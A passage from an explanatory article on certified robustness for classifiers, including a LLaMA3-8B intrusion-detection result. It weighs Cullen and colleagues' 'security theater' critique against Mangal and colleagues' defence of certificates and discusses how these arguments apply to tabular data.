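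Limiting the noise doesn't always certify more inputs, either. When LLaMA3-8B was trained and smoothed with noise on every feature instead, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 fell from 76% to 57% on CIC-IDS-2018 but rose from 82% to 99% on HIKARI-2021. The HIKARI-2021 certificates from this model also covered changes to the partly controlled features.

### Is a limited guarantee worth having?

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. One problem is that altered inputs can get certificates too. They also worry that the word "guarantee" could lead to what they call "security theater". A company that believes its model is certified against attacks may neglect other protections, and an attacker can then use a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover.

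They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing how far an input must move before the model's prediction can change, and recommend showing them only to trusted users. This matters more when the attacker can only send queries, since an attacker with a copy of the tree can already find the smallest attack by exact search.

Cullen and colleagues accept that an incomplete guarantee still improves security, but think false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. They support this mainly with an analogy to privacy guarantees that companies use as advertising, and don't present evidence that users of certified models have dropped other defences. Their argument is a good reason to state exactly which changes a certificate covers, but a weak reason to withhold one.

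Mangal and colleagues make a stronger case for certificates, arguing that even a limited one rules out every attack within its radius, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

Mangal and colleagues also prove that expected accuracy under any attack within the radius is at least the certified accuracy on unaltered data, apart from the error from using a finite test set. The proof assumes that no change within the radius alters the correct answer. They consider this realistic, but it is doubtful for tables in which the classes overlap, such as Chandra and colleagues' diabetes data.

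They also argue that nobody can formally define when two images mean the same thing, so a small radius is the best available substitute. This argument is less convincing for tabular data, where each column has a known meaning. A lender can write down which fields an applicant could falsify, in which direction, and roughly how hard that would be, and Treant and TreeCert can use that description directly.
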